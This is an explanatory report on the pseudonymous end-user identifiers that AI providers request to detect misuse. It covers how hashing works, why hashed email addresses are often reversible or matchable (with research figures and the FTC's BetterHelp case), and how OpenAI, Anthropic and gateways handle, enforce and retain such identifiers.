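# Whether pseudonymous user identifiers let AI providers track misuse without tracking people

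## What is a pseudonymous user identifier, and why would an AI provider want one?

A pseudonymous user identifier is a string of characters that stands in for a person's name in a computer system. Bank account numbers and forum nicknames work in much the same way. In the AI industry, one company sends the identifier to another with each request to an AI model. This is meant to let the company running the model tell one person's requests from another's without learning who anyone is. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the instructions for a service that passes requests on to several AI companies, the identifier shows whose request it is "without sending anything that identifies that person".

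A provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs a model and sells access to it. A deployer builds a product on that model and sends its users' requests to the provider. An end user is the person using the product, who usually has no account with the provider and may not know which provider it is. Anthropic distinguishes the same three parties in its constitution for its Claude models, but calls deployers "operators". The end-user identifier is the string that the deployer attaches to a request.

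### One request, from the screen to the model

When a student who signed up for a homework app with the address myemailaddress@example.com sends a question about photosynthesis, the text goes first to the app's own server, which has the student's account and email address on file. The server then sends its own message to the provider. In the sample requests in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, that message contains the name of the model, the text, and a secret key that identifies the customer, which here is the homework app. The answer returns to the student through the app's server.

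The provider receives the whole question but learns nothing about who asked it beyond what the question reveals. Thousands of students look like a single customer with heavy use. The provider may also keep what it receives. For example, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days.

An end-user identifier is one line added to a message, such as "user_123456" in OpenAI's sample. The rest of the message is unchanged, but the provider can now group messages by author.

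Suppose a homework app has 50,000 students and one of them keeps asking how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Without user identifiers, the AI provider can see that someone using the app's account is a problem, but it can act only against the whole account. For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI's software grades requests by risk. A customer whose requests are repeatedly graded high-risk gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts that customer off from the model, and the other 49,999 students lose their homework help too.

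Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers the company's models with the strongest hacking abilities, a deployer that sends no per-user identifier may temporarily lose access for its entire organisation. If the deployer does send one, OpenAI may suspend only the affected user, after human review and warnings. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to AI providers, similarly warns in *User Tracking* that requests without an identifier all share one account-level identity, so a block triggered by one end user can affect everyone on the account.

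This difficulty predates AI. Websites often fight abuse by blocking the network address it came from, which also blocks innocent people who share that address. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), the Internet Architecture Board's guidance for engineers, describes this problem. Although it is a privacy document, it recommends more identification here, with actions attributed to individuals through proper authentication.

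A deployer can often find the culprit itself. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises deployers to store an ID with every call so that they can trace offending content in their own systems. But this works only if the deployer keeps good records and bothers to search them, and the provider can't check either. An identifier lets the provider act without the deployer's help. It also makes the provider's complaints more useful, since OpenAI can point to one user's conduct where it could previously point only to the customer's. Both companies let the deployer decide whether to send identifiers, though the choice is perhaps less free given what OpenAI may do to a customer that sends none.

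### Hashes, salts, keys and random codes

Providers ask the homework app not to send a user's email address. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells deployers to hash the username or email address to avoid sending "any identifying information", and Anthropic wants any IDs hashed to help protect end users' privacy.

A hash is a fixed-length code that a mathematical function computes from an input. Ed Felten, then chief technologist of the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, explained in a 2012 post that the output is as unpredictable as mathematicians can make it, except that the same input always gives the same output. Nobody knows a feasible way to run a good hash function backwards, unlike simpler functions such as adding 17 to a number, which can be reversed by subtracting 17.

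The student's address happens to be the worked example in Gravatar's *Creating identifier (hash)*, from a service that looks up profile pictures by hashed email address. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns myemailaddress@example.com into

84059b07d4be67b806386c0aad8070a23f18836bbaae342275dc0a83414c32ee

and does so every time, on any computer. With three capital letters and a stray space at the end, the same address gives a code that begins bbb8db82 and has no visible resemblance to the other. Gravatar therefore tells developers to strip the spaces and switch to lower case before hashing. An app that skips this step can end up with two codes for one person.

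The iron rule has an awkward consequence. Anyone who can guess the address can hash the guess and see whether the codes match, which is called a dictionary attack. Developers have three common ways of changing what goes into the code:

- A *salt* is an extra value that the developer mixes into the input. The US standards agency's glossary entry, NIST's *salt*, gives as its usual meaning a non-secret value that stops an attacker from reusing work done on one case in another.
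- A *secret key* also goes into the calculation, but the developer guards it. The result is a keyed hash, which NIST's *Keyed Hash Algorithm* defines as a code computed from both a message and a secret key. Nobody without the key can test guesses.
- A *random code* involves no calculation on the address at all. The app draws a string by chance and notes in its own table that the string belongs to this student.

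People often confuse salts with keys. In the comments under his post, Felten first recommended using a salt that stays secret. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky objected that a salt, by definition, is stored unprotected next to the hash, and Felten agreed that he had used the wrong word and meant a protected secret. A customer who hears that a provider salts its hashes therefore learns little without also knowing who can read the salt.

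### Pseudonymous and anonymous

All of these codes are pseudonyms. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, a reference work for privacy researchers, define a pseudonym as any identifier of a person other than one of their real names. They also warn that "pseudonymous" means only that a stand-in is used, which may or may not hide the person in a given setting, while "anonymous" describes how well hidden the person is.

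In this report, data is pseudonymous if it carries a stand-in that someone with additional information can link to the person. It is anonymous if nobody can make that link by any means reasonably likely to be used, a test that comes from data protection law. FTC staff use a stricter test in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), counting data as anonymous only if it can never be associated back to a person.

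Cooper and colleagues treat anonymity as relative to an observer. A person is anonymous within the set of people whom that observer cannot tell apart, and the set is smaller for a better-informed observer. The homework app has the student's account on file, so it can tell which student the code refers to. The provider has the code and the text, and how much it can learn from them depends on which of at least three kinds of privacy one has in mind.

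**Reversal** means recovering the name or address from the code. Hashing is meant to prevent this, and it is the risk that the providers' instructions address. A recipient that already holds a long list of addresses can do this more easily. In its case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service, the FTC alleged that the company sent Facebook hashed email addresses knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing, and that Facebook then learned who was seeking counselling and used the information to target advertisements.

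**Linkability** means being able to tell that two requests came from the same person, even without knowing who that person is. Pfitzmann and Hansen call two messages unlinkable if, for the observer, the probability that they share a sender stays close to one divided by the number of possible senders. If the homework app has 50,000 equally active students and the observer has no other information, that probability is 1 in 50,000 for two questions picked from its traffic. If both questions carry the same end-user identifier, it rises to nearly 1, unless students share a login. Nobody has to reverse the identifier to link the questions. In 2015 the FTC brought a case against Nomi, a firm that followed shoppers around stores by their devices' network addresses. Nomi had hashed the addresses before storing them, but the FTC noted in its complaint that the result was "still a persistent unique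 identifier".

**Re-identification** means finding out which real person a pseudonymous record belongs to. The main risk here is that the text itself can identify the person. Homework often has the student's name at the top, and if the student pastes that in with an essay, the provider has the name no matter how carefully the app made the user's code.

These three interact. Because of linkability, once one request gives away a name, every other request with the same code is tied to that name too. In a second post, summarised by the privacy professionals' association IAPP in *Felten* (2012), Felten said that an observer can follow an online pseudonym over time and that the accumulated details may eventually identify the person. The text of requests can also make them linkable. Pfitzmann and Hansen note that messages can reveal a common author through style, favourite phrases or recurring grammatical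 errors, so the 1 in 50,000 above was too optimistic for a provider that reads the questions.

### Linkable on purpose

Hashing an address makes it harder to recover, but the provider can still link requests from the same person. The provider needs that link to recognize a tenth suspicious request as coming from the person who sent the other nine. OpenAI therefore asks for a stable ID on each request, and OpenRouter tells deployers to avoid random strings that change from one request to the next.

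Privacy engineers give the opposite advice. According to Cooper and colleagues, a pseudonym protects better when people use it less often, in fewer contexts, and often replace it with a new, independently chosen one. The extreme case is a new pseudonym for every request. Pfitzmann and Hansen call this a transaction pseudonym and rank it as the most protective kind, provided nothing else links the requests. But it would be useless against repeat abuse, because each offence would appear to come from a new user.

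So the identifier is useful only if it links some of a user's activity. The open questions are how long those links should last, from one conversation to several years, and whether they should cover one product or all of them.

### Two apps, one email address

The last of those choices is easy to overlook. Suppose the same student uses the same email address to sign up for a counselling app that an unrelated company built on the same provider's model. Both deployers follow the advice to hash the address, and both run SHA-256 on the tidied-up version without a key, so both send the provider the code beginning 84059b07.

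The provider now receives algebra questions from one customer and conversations about panic attacks from another, both under the same code. Without reversing the hash or learning the student's address, it could see that the student who struggles with quadratics also has trouble sleeping. If the student once pasted in an essay with their name at the top, the provider could link that name to the counselling conversations too. Neither deployer needs to know that the other exists, and the student sees none of this. The matching codes make the comparison trivial, though whether a provider would ever make it depends on its policies.

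In Pfitzmann and Hansen's scheme, the hashed address behaves like a person pseudonym, a stand-in used for the same person across many different contexts, as a social security number is. If each app instead gave the student its own random code and kept using it, the provider could still detect repeated bad requests within either app, but would have no shared code to connect the student's activity in the two. However, if the provider blocked someone in the homework app, it would have no record of their misuse under their code in the counselling app.

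## What do AI providers ask for, and what happens when an identifier is flagged?

What a provider can link depends first on what it asks deployers to send. OpenAI used to collect end-user identifiers in a field called `user`, both to detect abuse and to save money. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* describes the safety identifier as the field's replacement for detecting abuse. The savings come from requests that begin with the same text. OpenAI can reuse work it has already done on that text and charge less, but only if the requests reach the same machine. In *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*, a thread on its developer forum, OpenAI explained that it picks the machine by customer and by a hash of roughly the first 256 tokens (word fragments), and that the `user` value could improve this routing.

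These purposes conflicted. If a homework app starts every request with the same long teaching instructions, a different `user` value for each student may scatter the requests over many machines, and the app may lose its discount. A developer in the thread complained about this. OpenAI then split the field in two, with `prompt_cache_key` to route requests and `safety_identifier` to detect abuse. On the day the new fields appeared, a forum member told sceptical developers that sending a user ID was up to them. The member had heard "zero anecdote" of OpenAI using one to prevent a ban or report a bad user.

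### A field for a biology problem

OpenAI introduced the safety identifier with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI did so because it was taking the precaution of treating GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and it had never before offered deployers a model in that category. It also expected anyone seeking help with a biological weapon to probe the model persistently over weeks or months.

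OpenAI can ban such a person from ChatGPT, its own chatbot, because it holds the account. When requests come through a deployer, OpenAI has trouble telling whether the deployer wants the dangerous information or an end user is seeking it without the deployer's knowledge. The new field was meant to help OpenAI and the deployer respond to the right person. If OpenAI saw repeated requests for harmful biological information, it would recommend that the deployer use the field, and it might cut off a deployer that declined. It also reserved the right to ask deployers for payment or identity information. So OpenAI may want to know exactly who owns the homework app but ask only for a code for each student.

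### What goes into the field

OpenAI currently accepts a hash of the deployer's own internal user ID, as well as a hashed email address. For visitors who have not logged in, it accepts a session ID, a code for a single visit. OpenAI recommends sending an identifier for products with individual users but does not require it.

Neither guide names a hash algorithm or mentions a salt or a key. A deployer follows the instructions whether it runs plain SHA-256 or a keyed hash on an email address. OpenAI receives a code of the same length and appearance either way, but only the plain hash is open to a dictionary attack.

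The sample code follows neither route. It sends "user_123456", which looks like an account number and is not a hash. (One sample omits the underscore, so a system that requires exact matches would treat it as a different user.) A developer who copies the sample and fills in the app's own account numbers will send OpenAI raw internal IDs. This is arguably better for the student than sending a hashed email address, since an account number means nothing outside the homework app, but it is not what OpenAI asks for in the accompanying text.

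The deployer also has to send the same identifier to each service separately, because an identifier sent with text requests does not carry over to image or voice requests.

OpenAI asks for little information about end users but encourages deployers to collect a good deal. It advises that users should generally register and log in, that linking an existing Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook account may help, and that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells deployers to associate every upload with a user, keep usable records, and include as much information as possible to help identify the suspect when they report child sexual abuse material to the authorities. So someone still needs to know who the user is, and the safety identifier leaves that knowledge with the deployer.

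### From a slow answer to a lost account

Enforcement starts with software that scans conversations. In GPT-5's biology safeguards, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a second model checks whether the answer is safe to show. OpenAI tuned both to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. OpenAI reports that, on a test set of deliberately difficult cases, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous material, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. Ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline cases, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a typical user gets flagged by mistake.

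OpenAI then describes several steps, from mild to severe:

1. OpenAI delays the answer. A chatbot's text normally appears piece by piece as the model produces it. For a user who may be breaking the rules, OpenAI may hold the text back until it has run additional checks. It suggests that deployers add a loading spinner.
2. If the answer fails the check, the request stops and the user sees no text at all.
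3. In a "high confidence policy violation", OpenAI blocks the identifier. Every later GPT-5 request that carries it returns an error.
4. If violations keep coming from the same deployer, the whole organisation can lose access, usually after the warning email and the seven-day period described earlier.

The block works only as well as the deployer's own sign-up process, and OpenAI asks deployers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts.

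OpenAI has no contact details for the student, so it can't tell them any of this directly. OpenAI's *Safety*, a reference page for programmers, describes a "safety case", a record that the deployer can fetch. It contains an identifier, a time, a notice marked either "warning" or "deactivation", and a reason, which may be blank. The deployer has to look up whose identifier it is and decide what to tell them. If the reason is blank, the deployer may have little to pass on.

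How far a block reaches is also unclear. OpenAI describes the identifier as "completely blocked from OpenAI model access", which, read literally, would apply at every company that uses its models. An abuser with account number 123456 at one company would then lock out user 123456 at all the others, so OpenAI presumably also checks which company sent the identifier. If it doesn't, a student whose homework app and counselling app both send the same hashed email address could lose access to both because of something typed into one.

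### Blocked for good, or for a week

OpenAI says in its general guide that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", and it gives no end date for the block and describes no appeal. But in its guide to cybersecurity checks, OpenAI describes the suspension that follows human review and warnings as temporary. A deployer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can contact support to have access restored before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI says in the same guide that it is still calibrating these safeguards and may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

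Both statements can be true, because the general guide's blocks currently concern suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, while the cybersecurity guide applies to models with strong hacking abilities, such as GPT-6 Cyber. Defenders and attackers often ask such models for the same things, which is a good reason to make the penalty reversible. The phrase "cannot currently" also reads more like a description of a missing software feature than of a considered policy.

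If OpenAI blocks a microbiology student by mistake, and the student's homework app builds its identifiers by hashing email addresses, the app will produce the same blocked identifier every time the student logs in. The student can complain only to the app. The app can complain to OpenAI, but OpenAI says it has no way to lift the block.

By April 2026 OpenAI was also using the safety identifier field against hacking. According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the identifier lets the company attribute behaviour to specific end users and aim its response at them. OpenAI may act when it sees signs of malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes".

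OpenAI lists a range of responses in the GPT-5.5 card. It may monitor an account more closely, filter the model's answers more strictly, or prompt the user to apply for Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for verified defenders. It may also restrict access to the model's hacking abilities, or suspend or ban the account. For some customers that do a lot of cybersecurity work, OpenAI preserves content that its classifiers flag as a severe risk so that its teams can investigate.

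### Anthropic, Meta and the rest

Anthropic's equivalent field, `metadata.user_id`, is also optional. Its API reference asks for a UUID (a long code, usually random), a hash or some other opaque value, and forbids names, email addresses and phone numbers. Anthropic says only that it "may use this id to help detect abuse", and it publishes no sequence of penalties tied to the field. Its wording is a little more protective than OpenAI's because the first suggestion, a UUID, need not be derived from the person's details. But a deployer that sends a plain hash of an email address complies with both companies' instructions.

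Anthropic is also testing *User Profiles*, which can hold far more than a pseudonym. A deployer registers its end customers, receives an ID for each, and sends that ID with the requests it makes for them. According to Anthropic, a profile can represent an individual end user or a company to which the deployer resells access to Claude. In a version from spring 2026, the deployer could add a display name and up to 16 other entries of its choosing. Each entry could have a label of up to 64 characters and a value of up to 512, so the entries could hold about 9,200 characters in total. Anthropic can also give a profile an approval and later withdraw it.

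This resembles a customer file. That seems reasonable for a reseller's corporate clients, since a company's name is rarely a secret. The privacy of a student's profile in the homework app would depend on how much the app's developer chose to include in it.

According to Vercel's list of where its gateway sends identifiers, Meta has a field with the same name as OpenAI's, `safety_identifier`. Microsoft and Google appear in the list only as hosts of other companies' models. OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure receive OpenAI's field, and Claude models on Google's Vertex receive Anthropic's. Vercel lists no field for Google's own Gemini models or for xAI's Grok, but Google and xAI may still accept identifiers from deployers that connect to them directly.

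### What gateways do in between

Many deployers reach providers only through a forwarding service, or gateway, such as OpenRouter or Vercel. The gateway also handles the identifier, and these two companies do so quite differently.

OpenRouter never forwards the deployer's value unchanged. When a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter incorporates the value into its own hashed identifier and sends that. It does not publish how it calculates this identifier. If the calculation includes the deployer's account, the provider will receive two different identifiers when two apps send OpenRouter the same hashed email address, and it cannot connect them by identifier alone. OpenRouter still receives the original values from both apps.

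OpenRouter also lets organisations register their end users' identifiers in advance, which helps with record-keeping but has little to do with enforcement. Each identifier is case-sensitive and permanent. If a deployer deletes one, OpenRouter only marks it inactive and keeps it reserved, and the user can still send requests.

The deployer sets one identifier, and Vercel passes it along in the field that OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic uses. If one provider is unavailable and the request falls back to another, the same identifier goes with it. The student's questions may therefore reach OpenAI on Monday and Anthropic on Tuesday under the same code. A deployer can avoid this by setting separate values for OpenAI and Anthropic, which override the common one.

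An identifier's length can also make a request fail. Vercel allows 64 characters, the length of a SHA-256 code in its usual form, while OpenAI allows 128 for image requests. *AI Gateway*, a user's bug report on Vercel's community forum, describes a request to an OpenAI model that included an Anthropic-style identifier of more than 64 characters. The request failed on the customer's own OpenAI key, and Vercel then reran it and billed it to the customer's Vercel credit. A deployer could avoid this by leaving the identifier out, but the provider could then no longer tell users apart.

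### When the provider keeps no text

Some customers handle health records or bank data and do not want a provider to store their text. OpenAI offers approved customers zero data retention, which means it does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. In exchange, OpenAI holds these customers responsible for making sure their users follow its policies.

Identifiers still matter under zero retention. OpenAI screens the text as it passes through and may stop a suspicious request, sometimes partway through the answer. If suspicious hacking activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may limit access for either the individual safety identifier or the whole organisation, as it does with other customers. To apply a threshold across several requests, it presumably keeps some running record of the identifier after discarding the text. Anthropic says that under its own zero-retention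 agreements it discards the text but keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy.

Zero retention has exceptions even for the text. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review. It may also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. It then either stores the customer's text in encrypted logs that staff may read only if the law requires it, or keeps flagged text that staff may read.

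In 2026 both companies decided that they could not catch the most serious misuse by judging requests one at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, each of which may look unremarkable, in the hope that one will work. Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has therefore kept the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Its staff cannot read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, software flags it, and Anthropic logs each access.

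OpenAI chose a different design, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two designs as rivals. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or is stored on OpenAI's and encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only the category and severity of what they find. The customer sees the full alert and can decide whether to share the content, for instance to appeal.

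This protects the text from OpenAI's employees, though software still has to read it. The system also needs a way to identify related interactions. An end-user identifier would be the obvious choice, but OpenAI's announcement does not mention one.

### How long the records last

Both companies publish retention periods for the text of requests. They publish much less about the identifiers that came with it.

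| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers, by default | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| Flagged content | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm; no maximum given | Up to 2 years |
| Classifier results | Part of the 30-day logs | Up to 7 years for flagged chats |
| Text under zero data retention | Not kept, apart from the exceptions above | Not kept, except flagged content (up to 2 years) and the most capable models (30 days) |
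| End-user identifiers | No period given | No period given for `metadata.user_id`; user profiles last until the deployer deletes them |

The OpenAI column comes from the data-control rules that OpenAI publishes for deployers. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives its standard retention periods, and its *API and data retention* gives the zero-retention terms and the rule for profiles. Anthropic's rules do not cover every use of Claude. When a deployer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, for example, Amazon processes the data under its own retention rules.

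Some of what is missing from the last row can be inferred. OpenAI rejects all future requests from a blocked identifier and cannot undo the block, so it has to keep a list of blocked identifiers for as long as the blocks last, currently indefinitely. It is less clear how long OpenAI keeps other identifiers. They may be deleted with the 30-day log, but OpenAI expected the most dangerous users to probe its models for weeks or months, and deleting records after 30 days would lose the early attempts of someone who continued for three months.

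Anthropic keeps classification scores for seven years but does not say whether a score stays attached to the end-user identifier sent with the request. If it does, a student whom the software flags at 15 could still have a record under that identifier at 22, long after Anthropic has deleted the conversation that would show whether the flag was fair.

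## Can a hashed email address be turned back into the address?

A hashed email address can usually be turned back into the address without breaking the hash function. If the homework app sends a plain SHA-256 hash of a student's email address, an attacker can recover the address with a dictionary attack whenever it is on their list of guesses.

*Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017), a critique of how Britain's statistics office disguised people's names, sets out two conditions for a hash to hide its input. There must be too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, and every input must be equally likely. The paper puts the minimum at 2¹¹² inputs, a 34-digit number. Email addresses meet neither condition, because there are far fewer of them and people choose them to be easy to remember.

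### Possible addresses and real ones

The first count may seem surprising, since email addresses vary so much. In 2012, a reader commenting on Felten's FTC post asked whether the varying length of email addresses, unlike the fixed length of Social Security numbers, might make their hashes nearly anonymous. Felten did not answer in the thread. In theory, the reader had a point. There are about 65 quintillion strings of 14 letters, the length of "myemailaddress", and that counts only one length at one email service, without digits or dots.

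But hardly any of those strings are real addresses. *Four cents to deanonymize* (Acar, Englehardt and Narayanan, 2018) cited an estimate of about 5 billion existing addresses. Someone trying to reverse a hash can try only addresses that people use, which turn up in leaks, on web pages and in marketing lists for sale. Five billion is roughly 2³², which is too few for security by a factor of about 10²⁴.

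Acar and colleagues also calculated the cost of hashing every email address in the world. In March 2018, Amazon rented out a machine for $24.48 an hour that could compute 450 billion hashes a second with MD5, an older hash function. At that rate, hashing all 5 billion addresses would take about 0.011 seconds. The machine cost roughly 0.7 cents a second, so the whole job would cost less than a hundredth of a cent.

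Those figures are old, and because they are for MD5, they make the attack look faster than it would be against SHA-256, which a deployer today is more likely to use. Ali and Dyo (2020), in *Practical Hash-Based Anonymity for MAC Addresses*, cite a 2018 experiment by Marx and colleagues that computed 6 billion MD5 hashes a second but only 844 million SHA-256 hashes. At the SHA-256 rate, hashing the 5 billion addresses would still take only about six seconds, probably less time than reading them from a disk.

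The lists of email addresses have also grown. By June 2024, Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their details have leaked, held 5.7 billion different addresses, more than the 2018 estimate of all addresses in existence. Its operator, Troy Hunt, confirmed the figure to Reardon, Egelman and colleagues for *Anonymity, Consent, And Other Noble Lies* (2026). Computing power is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, and an attacker's success depends almost entirely on having the right address to try.

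### Social Security numbers, surnames and phones

For some kinds of data a complete list exists, and then success is certain. Felten's example was the Social Security number. There are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and in 2012 a laptop could hash them all in less time than it takes to fetch a coffee. FTC staff wrote in 2024 that the job now takes seconds. (Felten's post displayed a hash that was supposedly of Felten's own number, then admitted that it was the hash of the words "my SSN".)

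This example proves less about email addresses than people sometimes suggest, because nobody has a complete list of them. It applies directly to hashes of the deployer's own user IDs, which OpenAI also accepts. If the homework app numbers its students from 1 to 50,000, hashing doesn't hide the numbers, though the numbers themselves reveal little about the students.

Surnames are also easy to list, and Australians use fewer than 400,000 of them. The Australian Bureau of Statistics had said publicly that it would convert names from the 2016 census irreversibly. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2018) advised the bureau in *Options for encoding names for data linking*. At a seminar for the bureau, they searched a directory of names for the one that matched a SHA-256 hash of a volunteer's name, and found it within a few seconds. So the problem isn't limited to old functions such as MD5. A surname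 is easier to recover than an email address but reveals less, since many people may share it.

They also explained why a more sophisticated code would not have let the bureau keep its promise. Anyone who can check whether a coded name matches a plain one can try every name in the directory until one matches. This is true of any method that gives each name a different code, even one that uses a secret key, although then only someone who has the key can do the checking.

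Wi-Fi devices are identified by 48-bit numbers called MAC addresses. These are a closer parallel to email addresses, because manufacturers have used only a small fraction of the roughly 281 trillion possible values. Demir, Cunche and Lauradoux (2014), in *Analysing the privacy policies of Wi-Fi trackers*, collected some 15,000 MAC addresses from devices in public places to learn which parts of the range were common. They then tried to reverse 1,000 hashed MAC addresses with an ordinary graphics card. They recovered 99% of them in 11 seconds with SHA-1, and in under three minutes with SHA-512, a slower hash function.

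Demir and colleagues had also read the privacy policies of 15 firms that tracked shoppers by Wi-Fi. Seven mentioned hashing as a protection, including Nomi, which the FTC pursued the following year. Marx and colleagues later reversed all of a million SHA-256 hashes of device numbers in 13 minutes and 22 seconds. But hardware makers receive these numbers in known blocks, and no comparable register exists for email addresses.

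### How many email addresses researchers have recovered

Without a register, the attacker has to find addresses or guess them. Acar and colleagues report that past studies recovered between 42% and 70% of hashed addresses with simple guesswork and limited resources. *The Pitfalls of Hashing for Privacy*, a tutorial by Demir and colleagues, uses email addresses as one of its case studies. GoSecure's *6 Privacy Pitfalls to Avoid for Developers* describes how the security company took 91 million hashes from Gravatar, the profile-picture service, and easily reversed 60% of them.

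Reardon and colleagues have since provided much stronger evidence. They approached data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information, and obtained free samples from four of them. The samples held 6.04 million hashed email addresses, which the brokers described as anonymous. The researchers and their helpers tried to reverse them in four ways:

| Method | Hashes tested | Share recovered |
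|---|---|---|
| Comparison with 1.65 billion leaked addresses | 6.04 million | 42% |
| Comparison with Have I Been Pwned's 5.7 billion addresses | 1.1 million | 88% |
| Invented but plausible addresses only | Random samples of 1,000 from all but one of the brokers | More than 50% |
| Repeated guessing with password-cracking tools | 6.04 million | 97% |

For the first method, the researchers found the leaked addresses by searching online for an hour or two. The last method took specialists a few days.

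The recovery rate doesn't seem to rise in proportion to the length of the list, although Reardon and colleagues expected it to. On the three samples that Have I Been Pwned could check, their own list found 48% of the addresses, and a list more than three times as long found 88%, less than twice as many. Some addresses rarely leak, and the specialists' guesswork accounts for most of the remaining gap. The third result also needs a little care, because the invented addresses came from no leak, but the researchers had looked at leaked addresses to learn what real ones tend to look like.

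A bigger limitation is that a broker's customers may not resemble an app's users. Brokers trade in addresses that people have handed out widely, which are the ones most likely to have leaked. An address that a student uses only for homework could be harder to find. The 97% figure therefore doesn't predict the result for any particular app, though it would be rash for a student to assume that their hashed address couldn't be recovered.

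The researchers also reversed a hash by hand. Merriam-Webster, the dictionary publisher, said in its privacy policy that it "anonymized" email addresses by hashing them, and it included a hash as an illustration. The researchers' first guess, example@gmail.com, was correct.

People without technical skills could pay a company to reverse the hashes. In 2018 the marketing firm Datafinder charged $0.04 to turn a hash back into an email address and promised to succeed 70% of the time. For a further fee it added the person's name, postal address and phone number. At $0.04 per hash, trying to recover the addresses of all 50,000 of the homework app's students would have cost $2,000. The 70% was a sales promise, not a test result, but researchers achieved similar rates.

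Reardon and colleagues found an even simpler product on sale, a database of 650 million email addresses with names, birth dates and three ready-made hashes of each address, one of them SHA-256. A buyer can look up a hash to find the address, like looking up a number in a reverse phone directory.

### Usernames

OpenAI's advice mentions usernames before email addresses, but there is much less evidence on usernames. Teleport's *The False Allure of Hashing for Anonymization*, an engineering post from a software company, points out that a username is usually public and easy to guess. It estimates that even with the deliberately slow hash functions made for storing passwords, which are often suggested, one processor core could check a given username against 100,000 hashed entries in less than a day.

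That calculation concerns finding one known user and doesn't establish what share of unknown usernames an attacker would recover. A recovered username may also not identify anyone. For example, "bluefox92" doesn't identify the student unless the student also uses it on a public profile.

### When the recipient already has the address

A company that already has the student's address on file can match the code to the student far more easily than a stranger who has to guess the address. It hashes its own customers' addresses, stores each code with the customer's name, and looks for the same codes in the data it receives. It doesn't need a leaked list, and the match rate depends only on how many people are customers of both companies.

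Looking up a known person in this way is an ordinary use of hashed addresses. Englehardt and Narayanan (2018), in *I never signed up for this!*, call it "the whole point of storing hashed email addresses at all". The advertising industry also relies on this kind of matching. In AdExchanger's *burning a hole in the invincibility of email hashing*, Anneka Gupta, a product executive at the data firm LiveRamp, defended hashing as irreversible and therefore very secure. Gupta's explanation began with the fact that two parties who use the same method get the same code for the same address, which lets them match their customers without reversing anything.

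### BetterHelp and Facebook

The best-documented example is BetterHelp, a counselling service. New customers gave their name, email address and birth date, and answered questions about matters such as depression, suicidal thoughts and medication. According to the FTC, BetterHelp promised several times during sign-up to use health information only for limited purposes, such as counselling. It then gave email addresses, IP addresses and information from the questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising.

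In 2017 BetterHelp uploaded the email addresses of all its current and former clients, nearly 2 million people, to Facebook so that Facebook could show them advertisements asking them to refer their friends. *BetterHelp Class Actions Allege Platform Illegally Shared Users’ Mental Health Data* describes a complaint alleging that a junior marketing analyst, a recent graduate with no previous marketing experience, decided what to upload.

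During 2017 and 2018, the lists grew to more than 7 million clients and website visitors. Facebook matched over 4 million of them with Facebook accounts, according to the FTC's complaint as quoted in Vumetric's *FTC* (2023), a security news item.

BetterHelp had hashed the addresses first. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, the FTC alleged that the hashing neither protected anyone's privacy nor was meant to, because the advertising platforms linked the hashes to their own user IDs. Facebook already had its users' addresses and only needed to compare hashes, which is easier than the complaint's phrase about undoing the hashing suggests. The other 3 million or so people presumably had no Facebook account under the address they gave BetterHelp.

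Facebook learned that the people it did match were on a counselling service's list, which was private information even without their medical records. According to Privacy Security Academy (2023), Facebook also used the list to find similar people and show them BetterHelp's advertisements, which allegedly brought in tens of thousands of new customers and millions of dollars.

BetterHelp denied wrongdoing and said it had followed "industry-standard practice". In July 2023 the FTC finalised an order requiring BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million and banning it from sharing health data for advertising. The order settled the case, so the allegations never went to trial.

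BetterHelp may have been right about the industry. Reardon and colleagues found that Taco Bell's Canadian website sent Facebook a SHA-256 hash of a customer's email address at sign-in. They also found that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had presented hashing as a protection when hospital patients sued it, but that Meta's expert witness had testified in its suit against BrandTotal, a firm that had collected data from Facebook, that BrandTotal's hashing of user IDs did not fully anonymise people.

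### Providers with customers of their own

An AI provider with a popular chatbot could match hashed email addresses to its own users, as Facebook did with BetterHelp's clients. OpenAI has the email addresses of people with ChatGPT accounts. If the student has an account under the same address that the homework app hashes, OpenAI could hash its copy of the address, compare the two codes, and connect the homework questions to a named customer. Meta, which has its own identifier field, also runs Facebook.

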